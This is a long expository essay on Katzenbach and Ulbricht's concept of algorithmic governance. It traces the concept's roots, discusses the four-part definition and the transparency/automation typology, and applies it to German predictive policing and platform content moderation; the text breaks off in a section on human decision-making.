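# Katzenbach and Ulbricht's concept of algorithmic governance

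## Where the idea of governing by algorithm came from, up to 2019

Christian Katzenbach and Lena Ulbricht published *Algorithmic governance*, an 18-page reference article, in the journal Internet Policy Review on 29 November 2019. Katzenbach was then a communication scholar at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, and Ulbricht was a political scientist at the Berlin Social Science Center. They examine the idea that digital technologies order society in a distinctive way, and trace it through the public sector, the management of workers and online communication, which researchers had mostly studied separately.

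They wrote the article for a new special section of the journal, which Katzenbach edited with Thomas Christian Bächle, a colleague at the institute. In their editorial, *Defining concepts of the digital society*, Katzenbach and Bächle (2019) observed that researchers, companies and policymakers were all coining terms, and that somebody had to ask which of these had analytic value and described anything new. The first articles covered five terms: algorithmic governance, privacy, platformisation, datafication (the conversion of human activity into data that can be processed and used or sold) and the filter bubble. The notion of the filter bubble, that algorithms seal people off among opinions they already hold, had shaped public debate for years despite little evidence that such bubbles exist.

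The editors argued that a concept highlights some aspects of reality and neglects others, and that its framing looks more natural the more people use it. "Concepts always bear their own politics", they wrote, and they admitted that their own selection leaned towards Western perspectives. The warning applies to the vocabulary of this field. Speaking of "regulation" by algorithm implies a regulator with a purpose. "Governance" is looser, and lets a writer describe an ordered situation without saying who ordered it.

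### The basic words

*Governance by algorithms* (Musiani, 2013) adopts the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie's definition of algorithms as "encoded procedures for transforming input data into a desired output". This definition is broad enough to include both a rule that takes a car's speed and the legal limit and returns "fine" or "no fine", and Google's ranking of web pages.

Government means the state and its organs, while governance is the coordination of social life by many actors, including the state. *Governance by Algorithms* (Just and Latzer, 2016) treats governance as an extension of government, horizontally to technology and private actors, such as an industry that regulates itself, and vertically to levels above and below the nation state.

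Social ordering is wider still. It is the continuing process by which people's behaviour and relations acquire a pattern, whether or not anyone planned it. A queue at a bus stop is a small example. In *Algorithmic social ordering*, Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht (2018) take from the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann the view that social order is "an ongoing human production". Regulation is one way of producing it. To distinguish regulation from other ways, they use the legal scholar Julia Black's definition of it as a sustained and focused attempt to alter others' behaviour according to set standards or purposes. Regulation is therefore intentional, unlike tradition, and lasting, unlike a spontaneous act of violence. Firms and associations can regulate, as states do, and what they do counts as regulation whether or not the people subject to it accept it as legitimate.

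### Feedback as a way to govern

The oldest source of the idea is cybernetics, a science that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and others developed after the Second World War. It studies control through feedback, in which a system measures the results of its actions and corrects the next one accordingly, as a thermostat does. The British consultant Stafford Beer applied cybernetics to business management and then to politics. In a 1971 essay, he complained of government's "immense inertia" and proposed a "liberty machine" to replace it, a network in which people would share information and make decisions in near real time.

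Beer got the chance to build one in Chile. Salvador Allende had won the presidency in 1970 on a programme of democratic socialism. By the end of 1971 the state had taken control of more than 150 enterprises, including twelve of the country's twenty largest companies, and it had little experience of running them. Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the nationalisation agency, asked Beer for advice, which led to Project Cybersyn. Medina (2015), in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, explains how it worked. Each day factory managers sent figures over a telex network to a central mainframe. The figures covered raw materials, energy and the percentage of workers present, which served as a measure of worker satisfaction. Operations researchers had worked out a normal range for every index. Statistical software flagged abnormal values and forecast each factory's performance so that planners could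 step in before a crisis. The designers added an economic simulator and a futuristic operations room in Santiago.

The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project before anyone could see how it would perform over the long run, and Medina concedes that parts of the argument built on it are speculative. Still, the project showed that computer feedback could be a method of national government and was not necessarily tied to free markets. In 1972, Beer had recommended that workers instead of engineers build the models of their factories. Medina sees a flaw in that plan, because once software held the workers' knowledge, a less friendly government or management could use it to do without them.

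In a 2009 paper on people in India who worked online for companies in the United States, the sociologist A. Aneesh argued that software held such work together when no bureaucracy reached across the continents to supervise it. He called this form of organisation "algocracy" and distinguished it from bureaucracy, which runs on formal rules, and from the market, which runs on prices. In an algocracy, program code organises the work by leaving the worker only the options that a programmer has provided. A clerk can break an office rule and take the consequences, but cannot submit an online form with a required field left empty. Unlike Cybersyn, which alerted people who then decided what to do, the software Aneesh described constrained the work directly.

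The phrase "algorithmic regulation" is the coinage of the American technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, who meant it as a recommendation. Good regulatory systems, O'Reilly (2013) argues in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, share four features:

1. a deep understanding of the desired outcome;
2. measurement in real time of whether the outcome is coming about;
3. algorithms that make adjustments as new data arrive;
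4. a periodic, deeper check on whether the algorithms themselves are correct.

Car electronics that adjust the mix of fuel and air work this way, and so do spam filters. O'Reilly's best example from public life is central banks, which manage the money supply. He complains that regulators usually focus on rules and seldom check whether the rules achieve anything. He argues that laws should state goals and limits, and that officials should constantly update the detailed regulations beneath them, as programmers update code.

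Medina compares Cybersyn with these four features and finds the first three. Chile had a goal (more industrial production), near-real-time measurement, and software that prompted adjustments, but the coup came before anyone could do much to check the statistics. O'Reilly's loop was therefore some forty years old. By 2013, smartphones, sensors and cheap storage had made it practical almost anywhere. The considerable confidence in private firms was also new. O'Reilly thought that passengers' ratings of drivers on Uber protected customers better than any amount of taxi regulation. He also saw that officials might reuse data for purposes other than the one it was collected for, and that a system that tracks speed also tracks location. He proposed strict limits on reuse and data that outsiders can audit.

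### Algorithms as rules and institutions

In May 2013 New York University hosted a conference with the deliberately ambiguous title "Governing Algorithms". Musiani, who attended, drew from the title a distinction that the field has kept, between governance *of* algorithms, in which legislators, courts and standards bodies govern algorithms and those who run them, and governance *by* algorithms, in which algorithms govern people. A search engine does the latter when it determines which pages people see first, as does Amazon when it relates each purchase to similar items and suggests the next book. Musiani describes this as a double automation: software analyses the data, and the results then automate the decision. That makes it hard to say who is in control. Users also influence the outcome, since search engines rank pages partly by counting the links and clicks that users produce.

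In *Governing Algorithms*, a discussion paper from the conference, Barocas, Hood and Ziewitz (2013) asked what exactly algorithms "do" and challenged the idea that "the algorithm" is one coherent thing to study. Their concern is fair, because Musiani's examples owe their influence at least as much to Google's near-monopoly on search and Amazon's purchase records as to any algorithm.

Just and Latzer, at the University of Zurich, narrowed the subject to what they call algorithmic selection, the automated assignment of relevance to selected pieces of information. Using a survey of more than 80 internet services, they sorted it into nine types, including search, filtering, credit scoring, automated journalism and crime forecasting. They argued that these algorithms are institutions in the social-science sense, meaning norms and rules that both limit what people can do and open up new possibilities.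 Such institutions shape behaviour without giving orders. A ranking affects what people pay attention to, which affects how they see the world and therefore how they act. Mass media had always done something similar, but through journalists and for a broad public, whereas algorithmic selection produces a different reality for each user and global companies mostly control it. All ten of the world's most visited websites in July 2015 used it in some form, and commercial companies ran all of them except Wikipedia.

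The two authors are careful not to claim that technology drives society. Developers design software, software changes what users do, users and lawmakers press developers to alter it, and no step comes first. They call this co-evolution, and it lets them treat an algorithm as both an instrument and a product of governance. Their concept of governance is broad, though. If it includes everything that shapes attention, it is difficult to name anything online that it leaves out.

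In *Algorithmic regulation* (2017), the legal scholar Karen Yeung took up O'Reilly's phrase without the salesmanship and gave it a strict definition. It refers to decision-making systems that regulate a domain of activity in order to manage risk or alter behaviour. These systems continually compute new knowledge from data produced by the domain itself, ideally in real time, and use it to refine their own operation, or prompt someone to refine it, towards a goal specified in advance. The definition excludes static lists of banned words and patterns that nobody intended, however much an algorithm contributed to them.

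Yeung also sorted such systems into eight forms, based on three design choices. A system either reacts to violations or predicts them, its standard is either fixed or adaptive, and it either imposes its decisions automatically or has a human "on the loop" who watches and can intervene. The scheme is useful because it separates questions that O'Reilly's loop combines. For example, a city may want offences to be detected automatically but object to automatic punishment.

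### The authors' own earlier steps

Katzenbach and Ulbricht had both worked on these questions the year before their 2019 article. In the German essay *Die Ordnung der Algorithmen* ("The order of algorithms"), Katzenbach (2018) objected that O'Reilly's enthusiasm loses sight of politics. Katzenbach argued that issues such as fair lending, sensible policing or a copyright law that serves the common good usually have no single functional solution, because people disagree about what the solution should achieve. This objection applies to O'Reilly's first step, on which the other three depend. Officials can use a feedback loop to check whether they are reaching a target, but not to decide what the target should be.

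Katzenbach's positive account starts from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's slogan of the late 1990s, "code is law". Copy protection for digital music is an example. The law distinguishes permitted from forbidden copying, but the software only makes copying possible or impossible, so it may block a copy for classroom use that the law allows. Katzenbach combines Lessig's idea with a sociological theory in which formal rules, norms and shared interpretations all stabilise social order, and he adds technology as a fourth element. All four make some conduct more likely and other conduct more laborious, without determining what people do. On this basis, he describes the algorithms of large platforms as "relevance machines", which decide what gets attention, and "regulation machines", which sort content into legitimate and illegitimate. They differ from older institutions because companies can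 alter them constantly, at little cost and without negotiating with anyone, and because people use them so routinely that they seldom think of them as rules open to dispute.

Ulbricht, with Florian Eyert and Florian Irgmaier, developed a set of tools for analysing such systems. They borrowed a scheme from the regulation scholars Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin, which Yeung had also used, and which divides regulation into gathering information, setting standards and modifying behaviour. They remarked that Yeung's contrast between automatic and supervised systems reveals little about how behaviour actually changes. Their main addition was to divide behaviour modification into coercion, inducement, the provision of information, and influence that exploits people's non-rational habits. They used Uber as a test case and found that it used all four on its drivers. It shut out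 those with low ratings, raised fares where demand was high, suggested routes, and sent drivers who were about to log off a message about the money they would miss.

Speed control on a road shows how the three components fit together. On a street where the council wants fewer accidents, cameras gather information by measuring each car's speed and reading its number plate. They may only record offences, or the council may use past readings to predict where and when drivers will speed. The standard is the speed limit, say 50 kilometres an hour. It can stay fixed for decades, or a computer can lower it in rain and heavy traffic, as O'Reilly imagined. Either way, the limit is a substitute for the real goal, safety, which the cameras can't measure. The system can change drivers' behaviour by sending fines (coercion), offering careful drivers a cheaper toll (inducement), showing drivers their speed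 on a roadside display (information), or using painted lines, set progressively closer together, to make them feel they are going faster than they are.

As Eyert and colleagues insist, the components are intertwined and do not follow one another like phases. A limit that adapts to traffic needs a constant supply of readings, and drivers who slow down only in front of the camera distort those readings. People also argue about each component separately: how long the council may keep number plate data, whether the limit should favour residents or commuters, and whether a machine should issue fines at all. A speed bump, Katzenbach's example, is technology that orders conduct but is not algorithmic regulation. Somebody chose its height to slow cars to a certain speed, but it collects no data and cannot adjust itself.

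If navigation apps detect the slower traffic and send drivers down a quiet side street, the street may fill up and parents may stop letting their children play there. Algorithms would then have changed life in the neighbourhood, though no one set out to regulate it. Yeung's definition does not cover this case because it requires a goal specified in advance. Katzenbach and Ulbricht wanted a concept that would, so in 2019 they chose the broader term "governance".

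## What the 2019 article says algorithmic governance is

Katzenbach and Ulbricht define algorithmic governance as social ordering that relies on coordination between actors, is based on rules, and involves especially complex computer-based ways of producing knowledge. Each of these four parts can be read broadly or narrowly, and whether something counts as algorithmic governance often depends on which reading is used.

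Three ordinary examples help to find the limits of the concept. A traffic light runs on a fixed timer. A spreadsheet formula in a benefits office subtracts a household's income from an allowance to calculate the weekly payment. A video site's ranking system selects what each viewer sees next. All three are algorithms in Gillespie's sense, since each turns an input into an output by a set procedure.

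### The four parts of the definition

Social ordering is the broadest part of the definition, and all three devices meet it. The light gives a pattern to the way drivers and pedestrians share a crossing, the formula fixes who receives how much, and the ranking affects what millions of people watch. The pattern need not be planned, so a side street that fills up because of navigation apps also counts. Computation must change something between people to count, so use matters as well as code. Someone who uses the benefits formula at home to plan a holiday budget is not ordering society, although the formula is identical. *Governance by and of Algorithms on the Internet* (2020) makes a similar division between studies of a single algorithm, which may involve reverse-engineering its code, and studies of the social and technical setting in which an application operates. Applying the 2019 definition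 requires the second kind of study, because code alone cannot show whether anyone's conduct has changed.

All three cases involve coordination between actors. Engineers time the light and drivers adjust to one another. Legislators set the allowance, claimants report their income and clerks enter it. The video site's ranking depends on the company, its viewers, video makers and advertisers. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), introducing a collection of articles on algorithmic regulation, observe that those who run such systems often impose the rules instead of negotiating them. If coordination required agreement, the definition would exclude Uber's control of its drivers, one of the clearest cases in the field. Coordination can only mean that the actions of several parties are made to fit together, whether or not all of them had a say. The definition therefore excludes a person acting alone, such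 as someone who sets an app to lock their own phone at midnight.

The traffic light and the formula clearly involve rules. The ranking is a harder case because, if the company trained it on past viewing, no one wrote down that a particular viewer should see cookery before football. The software worked that out from data. Still, the company chose what the system should maximise, perhaps viewing time, and the software applies the same procedure to every video. That is enough for a rule if the word covers regularities that a machine has learned, as it must if the definition is to include most modern systems. On this reading, the condition excludes rather little, though it does exclude a manager's one-off order to a single employee and chance events such as a power cut that empties a street.

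The requirement of complex computer-based knowledge production therefore rules out more cases than the rest of the definition. On a strict reading, only the ranking system is algorithmic governance, because it estimates what each of millions of viewers will want to watch, which no staff of clerks could do. The traffic light's timer produces no knowledge about the traffic, and the formula produces a figure that a clerk could work out by hand.

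*Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm*, a study of contact tracing and risk assessment during the COVID-19 pandemic, helps explain what such production involves. People and devices first turn untidy reality into structured data that software can calculate with, and people and institutions then put the result to use. Both steps need much labour and equipment that the public seldom sees, and the arrangement can fail at either step. For example, a video site has to decide whether a viewer who fell asleep in front of a film "watched" it.

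Complexity comes in degrees, which makes the condition hard to apply. The traffic light would begin to qualify as algorithmic governance if it had cameras and a program that predicts queues, and so would the spreadsheet if it included a statistical forecast of next month's earnings. *Research agenda for algorithmic fairness studies* defines a related term, "algorithmisation", more sharply, tying it to reliance on autonomous predictions computed from data. But even a sharply defined complexity condition would identify what is new about these systems, which is a poor guide to harm, since a household that loses its rent money through a mistake in a simple formula is as badly off as one that loses it through a mistake in a complex model.

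### Why "governance"

Katzenbach and Ulbricht write about governance by algorithms. Because "governance" is broader than "regulation", they don't have to identify a regulator with a purpose, as Yeung's definition requires. The difference between the two terms is not clear-cut, though. Ulbricht and Yeung point out that neither has a canonical definition, and that scholars often choose between them according to the habits of their discipline. They chose "regulation" for their own collection, partly because people often use "governance" for the reforms of the 1980s, when the governments of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan handed public services to private contractors and the state supposedly moved from "rowing" to "steering". In their view, many algorithmic systems row, because they act directly on people rather than only setting a course for others to follow.

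The broader word "governance" can include systems that make no decisions. Ulbricht and Yeung describe two platforms sponsored by the United Nations, Haze Gazer and CycloMon, which map air pollution and cyclones so that officials can respond. Neither platform recommends or carries out a decision, so both fall outside Yeung's original concept. They can count as governance if the maps affect how officials and others act together.

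The computer models that governments consulted during the pandemic are a weightier example. Bartl (2024), in *Social and Ethical Implications of Digital Crisis Technologies*, treats them as tools of algorithmic governance. The Ferguson model, which was influential in Britain, divided the population into four groups and calculated how people would move between them: people who could catch the virus, people exposed but not yet infectious, the infectious and the recovered. Models of this general sort let ministers compare the projected effects of measures such as closing schools or banning gatherings. The ministers decided, but they chose among outcomes that the modellers had calculated for them. A concept that applied only where software issues or enforces decisions would miss that influence. The broader concept includes it, but makes responsibility harder to assign.

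### Influence without determinism

Katzenbach and Bächle credit the 2019 article with taking the growing influence of algorithmic systems seriously while avoiding technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt to the results. People who speak of algorithms that "govern" can easily imply this view. Katzenbach and Bächle describe the underlying theme, that technology allows a specific way of governing society, as longstanding. They give both technical and political reasons for its new appeal: data, computing power, better algorithms, and the interest of companies and governments in "seemingly" efficient and cheap solutions. The qualifier matters because an authority may buy a system expecting savings, whether or not any follow.

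Katzenbach and Ulbricht argue that algorithmic governance is "multiple, contingent and contested". It is multiple because it takes different forms in different contexts and jurisdictions. It is contingent because it could have turned out differently, depending on the interests and power of those involved. It is contested because people resist it.

Later research on users fits this position fairly well. The media scholar Noemi Festic found that internet users do not follow algorithmic recommendations blindly, and that those who are aware of risks find ways of coping with them. Ulbricht and Yeung, however, say that such users are few. *Creative entrepreneurship as a socially embedded form of work* reports something similar to Festic's finding about influencers, who earn money from an audience on social media. They adjust what they post based on guesses about what the platform's algorithm rewards,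 and these guesses differ from person to person.

This stance is in some tension with the article's starting point, the idea that digital technologies produce social ordering "in a specific way". It is hard to see what is specific about the technology if everything depends on context, yet any effect that is constant across contexts implies a little determinism. The two ideas are compatible if the constant part is a set of capacities. Computers make it easy to record what people do, compare them with one another and treat each of them differently, wherever the computers are used. Who uses those capacities, on whom and with what success varies. This reading can be tested, because it implies that two cities that install the same software may well end up with different practices. Evidence that the software reliably produced the same order everywhere would count against it.

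### Three fields under one term

Katzenbach and Ulbricht discuss the concept in three fields. One is the public sector, where officials use algorithmic systems to allocate services and assess citizens. They cite a study by Michael Veale and Irina Brass of what happens when public managers use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data. Supporters expect algorithmic systems to make services more personal and recommendations fairer, while opponents expect them to entrench existing injustice, especially for people who depend on the state.

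In labour management, the systems assign, monitor and evaluate work. Katzenbach and Ulbricht cite research by Christine Gerber and Martin Krzywdzinski on crowdwork, in which companies hand out small tasks online to large numbers of people. Specialists disagree about how much belongs under this heading. The review *Taylorism on steroids or enabling autonomy?* reports one broad definition, the management of labour by machine, which would include an electronic rota. A narrower one covers software that oversees and controls many remote workers, and lists features such as constant tracking and evaluation and the automatic implementation of decisions. According to the review, the broad definition is practical because it spares researchers a debate about how sophisticated a tool must be. The 2019 definition requires complex computation, so researchers who use it cannot avoid that debate.

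The third field is digital communication, where platforms rank, recommend and remove what people post. Unlike in the other fields, the decision is usually directly about a piece of content. This difference matters little to people who make a living from videos, because they earn less when their videos rank lower, and the platform has become something close to their employer.

A specialist in media law might treat a ranking as a question of free speech, and a specialist in labour law might treat the same ranking as a question of wages. Both would be right, which is a good reason to compare across fields. Katzenbach and Bächle argue for broad concepts like algorithmic governance because empirical studies tend to examine single aspects of a change and remain unconnected. Somebody therefore has to propose what the studies have in common. In the 2019 article, the common ground is mainly a set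 of shared concerns, including surveillance, bias, human agency, transparency and depoliticisation (the presentation of contestable political choices as technical matters).

Comparing fields also reveals differences that a study of one field would take for granted. A user who dislikes a video site can close the account, and a courier can leave a delivery company but loses the income, while a person on benefits cannot choose another state. Ulbricht and Yeung note that the public sector faces higher demands of legitimacy because the state can lawfully use force. The same scoring technique may therefore be tolerable in one field and unacceptable in another. The concept is useful as long as it leads researchers to ask why, but it does harm if the shared name leads them to conclude that a remedy that works on a video site will work in a welfare office.

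### Four types of system

Katzenbach and Ulbricht sort this variety into four types using two dimensions, transparency and automation. Transparency is the degree to which outsiders can know how a system works and what it decides. Automation is the degree to which the system carries out decisions without a human making them.

| | Outsiders can inspect the system | Outsiders cannot inspect it |
|---|---|---|
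| **A human decides** | Autonomy-friendly | Trust-based |
| **The system acts by itself** | Licensed | Out-of-control |

An invented example can illustrate all four. A city pays housing benefit to 40,000 households. Software compares each claim with tax and employment records and scores the likelihood that the household is hiding income from 0 to 100. A score above 80 can lead to a suspension of payments. One claimant, a cleaner, scores 84 because the software has mistaken her adult son's wages for hers. The model, the data and the threshold are the same in all four cases, which differ only in who decides on the suspension and who can inspect the system.

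In the autonomy-friendly version, the city publishes the model and its error rates, shows claimants their scores, and leaves the decision to a caseworker. The cleaner sees the wages on her record and explains the mistake, and the caseworker keeps the payments going. In the trust-based version, a caseworker still decides, but the office does not disclose the score or the reasons for it. The cleaner cannot point out the mistake because she does not know what it is, so she has to trust the caseworker, who may or may not notice it.

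In the licensed version, the software suspends her payments automatically, under rules that anyone can examine. She learns at once what went wrong, and a journalist or an auditor can discover the same mistake in hundreds of families' cases and press the city to correct it. But she still lacks the money for this month's rent. In the out-of-control version, the payments also stop automatically, but nobody outside the city administration can find out why.

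The example suggests that the two dimensions protect people in different ways, so a city cannot make up for lacking one by offering the other. A human decision-maker can correct the outcome of a single case, while openness lets outsiders find a mistake that affects many people.

Real systems seldom fit neatly into one cell. Ulbricht and Yeung discuss research by Rocco Bellanova and Marieke de Goede on security systems that flag people, such as travellers, for closer examination by an officer. A flag is more than advice, because the person flagged already suffers inconvenience and anxiety, but it is less than an automatic penalty. The invented caseworker is also hard to classify. If she has three minutes for each file and confirms nearly every score, she makes the decision only formally.

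Transparency is just as uneven. Bartl notes that even when the code is public, only specialists can understand how it works, and that opening one black box tends to reveal others, because a system usually has many connected parts. The city might publish its fraud model and still be unable to explain why the employment records listed the wrong person. It might also show the model to auditors but not to claimants, so that the system is transparent to some outsiders but opaque to the people it affects most.

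### What two dimensions leave out

The most serious omission is who sets the goals. In all four versions, the software looks for households that receive too much. The city could have used much the same records to look for households that receive too little. It could also have set the threshold at 95, which would spare more innocent people but miss more fraud. These are political choices, and a fully autonomy-friendly system can still implement a harsh one. Bartl draws the same point from pandemic research by Florian Eyert, who co-wrote with Ulbricht in 2018. None of the German models Eyert examined included the option of leaving schools and daycare centres open, so even reading every line of them would not have revealed that alternative.

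The two dimensions also don't cover whether a person can appeal. Suppose the licensed system suspends the cleaner's payments and fully explains why, but the city gives her no way to challenge the decision. Suppose instead that the out-of-control system stops her payments without giving a reason, but the law requires the city to resume them as soon as she objects and to prove its case before a judge. Most people would probably choose the second. A right of appeal can therefore matter more than which cell a system falls in, although some transparency usually makes an appeal easier to win.

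The typology also leaves out the stakes. A spam filter is highly automated, and its makers keep the details secret so that spammers cannot evade it. That puts it in the same cell as the worst version of the fraud system, yet few people worry about it. The label "out-of-control" is also misleading about who has power. The fraud system is beyond the control of claimants, journalists and perhaps the courts, but the city administration can switch it off at any time.

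The typology can be defended for its simplicity. Adding goals, appeals and stakes as yes-or-no questions would produce 32 types instead of four, and few readers would remember them. A researcher can also often establish the two existing dimensions from outside, by asking who signs the decision and which documents the city releases. These dimensions are particularly good at showing how a system changes over time. If a city starts with caseworkers and a secret score, then cuts its staff and lets the software suspend payments alone, its system has moved from trust-based to out-of-control, even though the model is unchanged.

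## Surveillance, bias, agency and transparency in policing and content moderation

Katzenbach and Ulbricht apply their concept to predictive policing and automated content moderation. The police act for the state and can send officers to somebody's street, while a platform is a private company that decides whether a post stays online. Despite these differences, Katzenbach and Ulbricht find that the same controversies recur across sectors: surveillance, bias, human agency, transparency and depoliticisation. How serious each one is depends a good deal on how the systems work.

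### From a burglary to a patrol

Predictive policing uses records of past crime to forecast future crime, and German police forces concentrated on forecasting burglary. In Baden-Württemberg, burglaries rose steeply from 2007 to 2014, and the police started a forecasting pilot in 2015, as Gerstner and Dohse (2022) recount in *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl*. Vepřek, Sibert and colleagues (2020) interviewed police officials in three other states for *Beyond Effectiveness*. Bavaria bought its system, PRECOBS, from a private company, while the police of North Rhine-Westphalia and Berlin developed their own, SKALA and KrimPro.

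The process starts when someone reports a burglary and an officer records the address, the time and how the burglar got in. PRECOBS then applies the "near-repeat" hypothesis, that homes close to a recent burglary face a higher risk for a short time because burglars return to areas they know. SKALA adds purchased data on rents, spending power and infrastructure. In Bavaria, Berlin and North Rhine-Westphalia, a central office calculates the probabilities. Local units in Bavaria and Berlin interpret them and decide whether to act, while in North Rhine-Westphalia the central office turns them into recommendations. Planners may then send a patrol to the area.

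The offences that patrols record go back into the data used to allocate later patrols, which can create a feedback loop. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month, and each patrol discovers ten. By chance, the police send two patrols to the first district and one to the second, so they record 20 offences in the first and ten in the second. If they then distribute patrols in proportion to the records, they will send two and one again, and the records will keep showing twice as much crime in the first district even though both have the same amount. If they instead send all three patrols to the first district, they will record 30 offences there and none in the second.

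*Algorithmic Policing*, an explainer from the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, describes this feedback loop and adds that the law strengthens it. Police may stop people and check their identity without any suspicion in places they designate as crime hotspots, and each recorded check can influence later analyses. The loop is weaker for burglary, since victims report break-ins whether or not a patrol is nearby, partly because their insurers want a police report. It is much stronger for drug possession, which the police mostly learn of by searching people. A force that extends a burglary system to street crime therefore makes the problem worse, even if it doesn't change the software.

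### Whether the forecasts work

A forecast can be accurate without reducing crime, and if police use it to prevent crime, its accuracy becomes hard to measure. If a patrol scares off a burglar, the forecast looks wrong. An official in North Rhine-Westphalia told Vepřek and colleagues, "We're working against our own forecast." A police force could get around this by withholding a random half of its forecasts from patrols and comparing the two groups of areas, but it would then have to explain to some burgled households that it had expected a burglary in their area and not told its patrols.

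The Berlin police announced in 2016 that an internal evaluation had found KrimPro's burglary forecasts seven times better than chance. How often such forecasts are right depends on how common burglary is. If an average area has a 1% chance of a burglary in the forecast period, a system seven times better than chance is right 7% of the time, and 93 of every 100 areas it marks will see no burglary. Vepřek and colleagues record no scientific evaluation of KrimPro.

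A 2023 analysis cited by AlgorithmWatch compared 23,631 predictions by the company Geolitica, formerly PredPol, with the crimes reported in Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 0.5% of the predictions, or under 120, matched a reported crime. Officers could therefore learn little from any one prediction. The low match rate alone does not prove that the software was worse than chance, because precise predictions of rare events will mostly fail.

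The evidence on whether the software reduces crime is no better. Burglary fell in Germany while forces were introducing it, but they were also taking many other measures against burglary, as the Bavarian official admitted. Vepřek and colleagues found no study of a system's effectiveness that other researchers had independently replicated. Forecasting may still be useful, but police forces bought and built these systems without knowing whether they worked.

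### Places and persons

The German burglary systems forecast where and when a crime is likely, while other systems forecast who is likely to commit one. The best-known example is Chicago's Strategic Subject List, or "heat list", which scored people on their likelihood of being involved in a shooting, as offender or victim. The criminologist Jessica Saunders and colleagues evaluated its 2013 pilot by comparing the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it. They found no sign that the list reduced gun violence, but the people on it were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. An arrest creates a police record, so a feedback loop can form around a person as well as a neighbourhood, and the record stays with the person if they move.

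The European Union's AI Act treats the two kinds of forecast differently. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. A detective may use software to help assess a suspect whom a witness has placed at the scene, but may not treat someone as a suspect merely because software has given them a high score. Many person-based systems outside the ban count as high-risk, and their users have duties such as assessing the effect on fundamental rights before using them.

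The ban does not cover forecasts about places, so KrimPro could continue. The distinction is sensible, because marking a street does not accuse any individual. Still, the forecasts affect residents if officers stop them more often, and AlgorithmWatch observes that these places are often where minorities live and work.

### What happens to an upload

On 15 March 2019, a terrorist broadcast his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. Users tried to upload the video again at least 1.5 million times in the next 24 hours, and Facebook's software blocked about 1.2 million of those attempts. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) uses the case to explain two techniques that public debate tends to group together as "AI".

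Suppose a user uploads a copy of a banned video with a watermark in the corner. The platform computes a "hash", a short string of data that serves as a fingerprint, and looks for a match in a database of hashes of banned material. Platforms use perceptual hashes, which capture features that people would notice, such as shapes, because an ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. In a simple version for still images, software shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 squares and notes whether each is lighter or darker than the average. The watermark may alter three or four of these values. If the platform counts up to ten differences as a match, it catches the copy. A higher limit catches more altered copies but also flags more unrelated pictures.

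Facebook added the fingerprints of about 800 versions of the Christchurch video to a database that it shared with other companies through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. People can produce variations so quickly that Facebook needed this many fingerprints and still missed some 300,000 uploads.

Matching finds only material that somebody has already identified. To detect a new propaganda video, a platform needs a classifier, which gives each new post a score estimating whether it belongs to a forbidden category. Engineers train the classifier on many examples that people have labelled as acceptable or not. Facebook sent suspected terrorist posts to specialist reviewers in order of score, highest first, and immediately removed those with very high scores. It removed 1.9 million items of Islamic State and al-Qaeda material in the first quarter of 2018 and more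 than 7 million in the second, but these figures do not measure how many removals were mistakes.

Matching and classification fail in different ways. When matching software flags a video as a copy, it is usually correct, but it cannot establish whether the copy is allowed. A news programme may show a few seconds of an attack to condemn it, and copyright law permits some quotation and parody. A classifier can be wrong about the content itself. When Google's Perspective, which scores comments for "toxicity", first appeared, it rated the single word "Arabs" 63% toxic and "I love führer" 3%.

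These systems date from the late 2010s. Someone still has to write the rule, but a company can now give it to a large language model along with a post and ask whether the post breaks it. This makes context easier to consider and policy much quicker to change, because a traditional classifier needs thousands of new labelled examples whenever the rule changes. The model can also give a reason for its answer, although a plausible reason may not describe how the model reached it.

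### Surveillance and the supply of data

Predictive policing and content moderation both depend on datafication, but they collect different data. A burglary forecast needs incidents, addresses and times, but not residents' names. Moderation software has to examine every upload, because nobody can know in advance which ones are forbidden. Facebook added text and audio to the shared database in 2018, from which Gorwa and colleagues inferred that the company was probably checking every ordinary status update as well. This kind of search covers every post but looks only for specific content, and is much less intrusive than a classifier that assesses what people mean.

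The more serious danger is that authorities combine data from different sources. The American company Palantir supplied German police with software that searches several databases at once, and in Hesse these included data on witnesses and other people not suspected of a crime. In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the use of such platforms in Hesse and Hamburg violated the right to informational self-determination, people's right to decide how others use their data. Hesse had to revise its police law and restricted some of the data sources and uses. In *Automating Injustice*, Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch argues that German authorities often develop and run such systems without an adequate legal basis.

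Faster searches change what the police can do with information they already hold. An officer who needs a day to connect a witness with an old traffic stop will do it only for a good reason.

### Bias in the data and bias in the rules

Most of the predictive systems that the civil liberties group Statewatch examined use historical data, often from the police and courts. Statewatch's *New technology, old injustice* argues that these data reflect existing biases and so lead to excessive policing of racialised groups, migrants and people on low incomes. In content moderation, similar bias comes from how people label training examples. If the labellers do not know that a group has reclaimed a slur as a joke among friends, the classifier will flag the group's own conversations.

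Better data would reduce these problems but not remove them. As Gorwa and colleagues point out, even a perfectly accurate classifier has to apply one definition of offence to people who disagree about what is offensive. The rule the software enforces can also be biased. Facebook once protected racial categories equally but not certain "sub-categories", such as black children. Its rules therefore allowed some racist attacks on them, and software that enforced those rules without error would have spread the injustice faster.

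A defender of these systems could answer that officers and human moderators are biased too, and that testing software on thousands of cases is easier than finding out what an officer was thinking. This is the best argument for automation, but it depends on somebody doing the testing. Of the three police forces Vepřek and colleagues studied, only North Rhine-Westphalia's had outside researchers help evaluate its system.

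### Who decides

German police insist that people remain in charge. Participants in the research for the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Vor die Lage kommen* described forecasting as a supplement to existing police methods. The Bavarian official told Vepřek and colleagues that it was "very, very important" for a colleague to make the final decision.

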